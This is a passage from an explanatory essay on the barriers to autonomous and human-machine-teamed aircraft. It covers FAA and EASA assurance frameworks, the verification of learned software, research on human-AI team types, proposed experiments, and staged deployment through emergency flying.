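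The point about prediction is too strong where developers can measure the result directly. Waymo could compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers without knowing how those drivers avoid crashes. But the comparison took tens of millions of miles of driving, and it was feasible because people crash cars often enough. Airliner accidents are so rare that a similar comparison would take many years, and passengers would bear the risk in the meantime.

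Regulators do write standards before the research is done, as the FAA did when it proposed requiring five hours of experience for drone coordinators. But an early standard may turn a guess into accepted practice, as happened with the pilot response times assumed in the design of the 737 MAX.

None of this shows that teaming is the *largest* barrier, because a question that comes first can still be easier than later ones. Neogi and colleagues don't rank the barriers, and they say their paper leaves aside important questions about AI. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, comes closer to calling teaming the largest barrier. It describes the safety assessment of autonomous systems as an open problem in basic research, particularly for human-machine teams. It also says that no method links the desired properties of a whole system to software requirements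 that engineers can verify. The air-taxi copilot project made that link for a small system, but only by assuming that the pilot would answer.

### Software that learned its task

Many computer scientists would name learned software as the main barrier. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), which summarises a series of workshops for the US computing research community, describes learning as perhaps the most remarkable difference between autonomous systems and earlier safety-critical ones. Engineers who verify a system before it enters service rely on what they know about the system and its surroundings. If the system keeps learning, that knowledge goes out of date. Topcu and colleagues therefore want engineers to verify such systems provisionally and keep checking their assumptions in service. Open environments make verification harder because they can change abruptly and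 may include people trying to fool the sensors.

Topcu and colleagues list human-machine teaming as one barrier to air taxis, alongside safety, security and operating at scale. They also cite a survey of 132 people in universities, industry and government about education for aerospace autonomy. The academics rated machine learning as the most important topic, while those in industry and government saw safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification as more pressing. The survey was about what students should learn rather than barriers to deployment, but it suggests that views on the main barrier depend partly on where people work.

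The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives a more specific reason to worry about learned software. Existing methods assume that a designer can explain every part of a design, and nobody can explain a neural network this way. The FAA also distinguishes *learned* AI, which the designer controls, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting in service. Because aviation has considerable experience with problems between people and automation, the FAA wants to treat them as ordinary human-factors problems unless AI adds new risks.

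But that experience has not solved the problem. The software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX did not use machine learning, and Europe's study of solo cruise flight ran into trouble over sleep and cross-checking, not neural networks. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) says that traditional methods for assessing failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour.

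Either barrier can block an aircraft by itself, so which is larger depends on the aircraft. Even if engineers could prove that any neural network was correct, EASA would still not know how well a lone pilot thinks after two hours in the dark. Nor would engineers know when a network might miss an oncoming drone just because psychologists could predict exactly what every pilot would do.

The two problems also overlap, because designers often use people to do what software cannot. With better software, the Waymo car in Austin would not have needed human help with the school bus. The problems overlap completely under the definition that Neogi and colleagues take from the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), which requires a machine teammate to be able to learn.

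In the slides for their paper, Neogi and colleagues warn against relying on either kind of assurance alone: "Design assurance will keep you happy, but dissimilarity will keep you alive". A backup that works differently from the main system may keep working despite a mistake that design assurance missed.

### Removing the person

People are hard to predict, so one answer is to build aircraft that do not need them. The safety argument would then not depend on assumptions about how a pilot reacts. The FAA's 2025 framework shows what would have to replace those assumptions. It divides automation into four categories, which apply to individual tasks rather than whole aircraft.

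| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

"Alternative" automation may have limits, because the pilot does the task in conditions the automation cannot handle. "Autonomous" automation has to behave appropriately in *all possible* conditions, since nobody can step in. Removing the pilot therefore eliminates one uncertain assumption but demands much more of the software.

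The case for full autonomy is strongest where people could not help. Topcu and colleagues describe a proposed lander for Jupiter's moon Europa that would have about 20 days to dig into the ice and analyse at least three samples. Waiting for instructions from Earth after every fault would use up much of that time. But the lander would carry no passengers, so a failure would lose the mission without killing anyone.

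On Earth, full autonomy still tends to involve people, but in different roles. Driverless taxis need remote assistants, and firefighters sometimes have to deal with the taxis. Designers replacing a pilot also need to know what pilots do. Neogi and colleagues say in their slides that either a pilot must be able to intervene or designers must find another way to reproduce the pilot's resilience. The research on human contributions is therefore just as relevant to people who want to remove the pilot.

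Their paper does accept that the research needed depends on the goal. If the aim is the best team, researchers need to compare ways of dividing the work. If the aim is full autonomy, they need to find out whether the technology is ready to take responsibility in situations nobody planned for.

### Designing for dependence

Amy Pritchett, who led the study of cookie-delivery drones, rejects the idea of an independent aircraft. According to Aerospace America (2026), she told a conference that nobody clears an aircraft for takeoff and then lets it operate without constraints. It always has to fit in with controllers, other traffic and the purpose of the flight. She therefore thinks engineers should design the whole team, even though an interdependent system is harder to design than an independent one.

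Pritchett's other argument concerns responsibility. Under US rules, a pilot can delegate authority to software and take it back, but remains responsible for the flight. If the software does not detect when it is reaching its limits, the pilot has to watch it constantly. Pritchett wants automation that reports what it is doing and why, and requests help when it is reaching its limits. She would have it handle routine radio calls and system checks, so that pilots keep flying and stay in practice.

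This would make the pilot's job more realistic, but it works only if the software can detect when it needs help. The Cruise software could not detect this, and even when software does request help, as in Austin, the person may give the wrong answer.

One figure in the article also needs correcting. The article says that a technical failure the pilots cannot resolve plays a part in just over half of accidents, but in the FAA working group's data that share is of *major incidents*. If the article's figure comes from that data, it supports Pritchett's case better than the article suggests, because the crews in those incidents kept their aircraft from crashing.

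The FAA agrees with Pritchett about responsibility but draws almost the opposite conclusion about teams. In its roadmap, it says that AI cannot be a copilot or take part in Crew Resource Management, the training that the air-taxi copilot project based its design on. In its 2025 framework, it tells designers to avoid the words "teaming" and "assistant". If pilots think of software as a colleague, they may expect it to fail as a colleague would, and it may be unclear who is responsible.

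The warning is sensible, but much of what Pritchett wants does not depend on the word. Engineers can restate "asks for help" as a requirement that the system issue an alert at a stated level of uncertainty, and then test it. The FAA framework also calls for designers to give pilots the information and controls they need to handle unforeseen conditions. The two sides disagree more about how to describe the machine than about what it should do.

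### What researchers mean by a team

Word choice matters more when researchers try to combine their results. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers that reported 54 experiments. It sorted the experiments by who leads, how members communicate, whether they could swap roles and how much they depend on each other. Five types covered 42 of the 54 experiments.

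| Type | Experiments | How the team works |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One AI advises one person, who decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work closely together |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI have different roles and need each other to finish the task |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job and share the lead |
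| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead |

In one "AI assistant" experiment, people estimated house prices, saw the AI's prediction and then adjusted it. In a "paired equanimity" experiment, a person and an AI scored goals together in a video game. Hughes and Habli argue that lessons from one type are unlikely to carry over to the other. They would have to drop 25 of the 54 experiments (46%) if a definition required the AI to be a real teammate with abilities of its own.

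The gaps are especially relevant to aviation. Most experiments paired one person with one AI. Some had several people or several AIs, but none had several of both, as a drone company with a team of coordinators would. None had a team with a leader outside it either. The operations supervisor in the proposed US drone rules, who is responsible for flights without directing each one, closely resembles such a leader.

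Only seven of the papers concerned aviation, the military or space. The review probably understates the amount of aviation research, because it included only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and many aviation researchers write about "human-autonomy" or "human-machine" teams. One author classified the experiments, and someone else might have classified some of them differently.

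Hughes and Habli offer a checklist of 12 questions for describing a team. It would also help safety assessors, who need to know whether an experiment used the same kind of team as the aircraft they are assessing. By these categories, the air-taxi copilot, which suggests a sensor and lets the pilot decide, would probably be an AI assistant, but under the strict definition it would be a tool.

### Turning the agenda into experiments

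The five subjects on NASA's list are broad, but researchers could turn each into a study. The designs and numbers below are illustrations.

To measure a team as a whole, researchers could run the same emergencies with the person alone, the automation alone and both together. Topcu and colleagues say that the best team should outperform the best person or the best machine. Suppose the person fails in 10% of runs and the automation in 8%. If their failures were independent and either could always rescue the other, the team would fail in

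0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008

or 0.8% of runs. In 500 runs that would be about four failures. If the team failed 15 times, it would still be better than either member alone, but something would be making them fail together or get in each other's way. The researchers could then look for the cause, such as a display that misleads both.

A study of new roles would keep the aircraft and the emergencies the same and change who does what. Neogi and colleagues describe versions of an automatic hover mode that differ in how much of the deceleration the automation controls. Researchers could measure how accurately pilots land with each version, where they look and how long they take to notice that the mode has not engaged. They could not test every arrangement, because six tasks that either the pilot or the software could do can be divided in 2⁶, or 64, ways. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*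 (Begum and Aqlan, 2025) found that most research on human-machine teams takes a technical perspective, which makes studies of how the division of work affects people more valuable.

Unforeseen dangers are hard to study because somebody has to invent them. In one possible study, a group could write the emergencies and keep them secret from both the crews and the engineers who build the automation. Half the crews would fly the aircraft themselves, and half would monitor it until something went wrong. The researchers would mainly compare how many flights each half saved. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, they would need about 80 crews in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference, far more than the nine crews in Europe's A350 trials. Each crew could take part only once, because a second emergency would be less of a surprise.

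A study of an AI component has to check whether the component is correct, meaning that it does what its requirements say. It also has to check for the "innocuity" that NASA's memorandum calls for, meaning that anything else the component does is harmless. Researchers could test the component on situations from inside and outside its training data, record its mistakes and replay them in simulated flights to see which ones endanger the aircraft. They should also train it several times from different starting points, which mattered for the air-taxi copilot.

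Communication studies could vary the wording and timing of a message and ask people to predict what the machine will do next. Some of the machine's advice should be wrong, to test whether the explanation helps people reject it. Neogi and colleagues note in their slides that explaining a system to its users may build trust without showing that the system deserves it. If all the advice in a study were right, the most persuasive explanation would look like the best one.

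### Starting with fires and hurricanes

Even good experiments will miss some hazards. Neogi and colleagues therefore propose introducing new kinds of teams in stages, starting with work such as fighting wildfires and bringing relief after hurricanes. The people exposed to the unknown risk should gain a lot from taking it, and operators should collect data that reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. (The paper describes the stages as "progressively more risk-tolerant", but the argument makes sense only if the most risk-tolerant work comes first.)

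The ethical part of the argument is strong for some flights. Suppose a family on a flooded roof has a 1 in 100 chance of dying before a boat arrives. An aircraft could reach them at once, but it crashes on one rescue in 1,000. They should take the flight, although no airline could operate with that crash rate. Somebody who could travel by car has no such reason to accept the risk. But the rescue flight would also endanger people who aren't being rescued, including people on the ground and the crews of other aircraft.

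Early flights would reveal common problems but provide poor evidence of safety. In 10,000 flight hours, a problem that occurs once in 1,000 hours would almost certainly appear, but one that occurs once in 100,000 hours would have only about a 10% chance of appearing. With no fatal accidents in that time, the operator could say with 95% confidence only that the fatal accident rate was below about one in 3,300 hours. The limit for a single catastrophic failure condition on an airliner is one in a billion hours.

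Topcu and colleagues describe a dilemma in which developers cannot deploy autonomous systems widely without assurance, but cannot complete the assurance without wide deployment. They think regulators may have to take calculated risks to resolve this, and during the Covid-19 pandemic they saw an opportunity for the FAA to allow more testing of delivery drones.

But they also stress that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. If an argument for flying over a wildfire with a professional crew were reused for carrying commuters over a city, much of the evidence about motors and batteries would still apply. The evidence about the team would be less useful, because the passengers would have different skills and a different role from the crew.

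Emergency flying is also difficult because of smoke, turbulence and crowded radio channels. The FAA takes the opposite approach in its roadmap, starting with lower-risk uses of AI. Neogi and colleagues themselves expect drone fleets to gain approval this way, starting with simple operations. Some flights could satisfy both principles by offering a large benefit while putting few people at risk. For example, an aircraft with nobody aboard could carry medicine across empty country to a town cut off by a flood.

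### Work under way

The last of the three NASA-funded projects behind the agenda ended in December 2024, four months before the agenda appeared. NASA was already continuing work on new roles in its Automation Enabled Pilot studies. In these studies, it is developing representative electric air taxis together with their automation, training and procedures, and collecting safety data from simulations and operational trials. NASA and Embry-Riddle's simulator research on how airline crews prevent trouble is relevant to the third subject, although those crews still have traditional roles.

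The European project JARVIS held a workshop with designers of digital assistants for aviation. In *Human-AI Teaming*, Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and Pape reported that the designers asked, among other things, how people and AI could interact smoothly and whether a teammate was needed or only a tool. The paper described automation as not yet good enough for effective teaming. Verhagen (2025) similarly wrote that machines lacked the skills to manage their dependence on people.

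*Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* (2025) proposes a research roadmap because people in the field have not adopted some earlier systems. Part of the reason is that those systems were hard to use or did not seem to help. A study designed to increase adoption could leave out the rare failures that matter most in a safety case. CRUSER lists Navy, Air Force and NASA programmes that might fund further work on assurance, but researchers would have to apply.

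In June 2026 the FAA and EASA promised to share more operating data for rulemaking, speed up the safe introduction of automated flight-deck technology and modernise training so that pilots stay competent (FAA, 2026). They did not mention new research on teams in the pledge. The shared data could still help researchers measure what pilots contribute, if the data include the problems that crews prevent.
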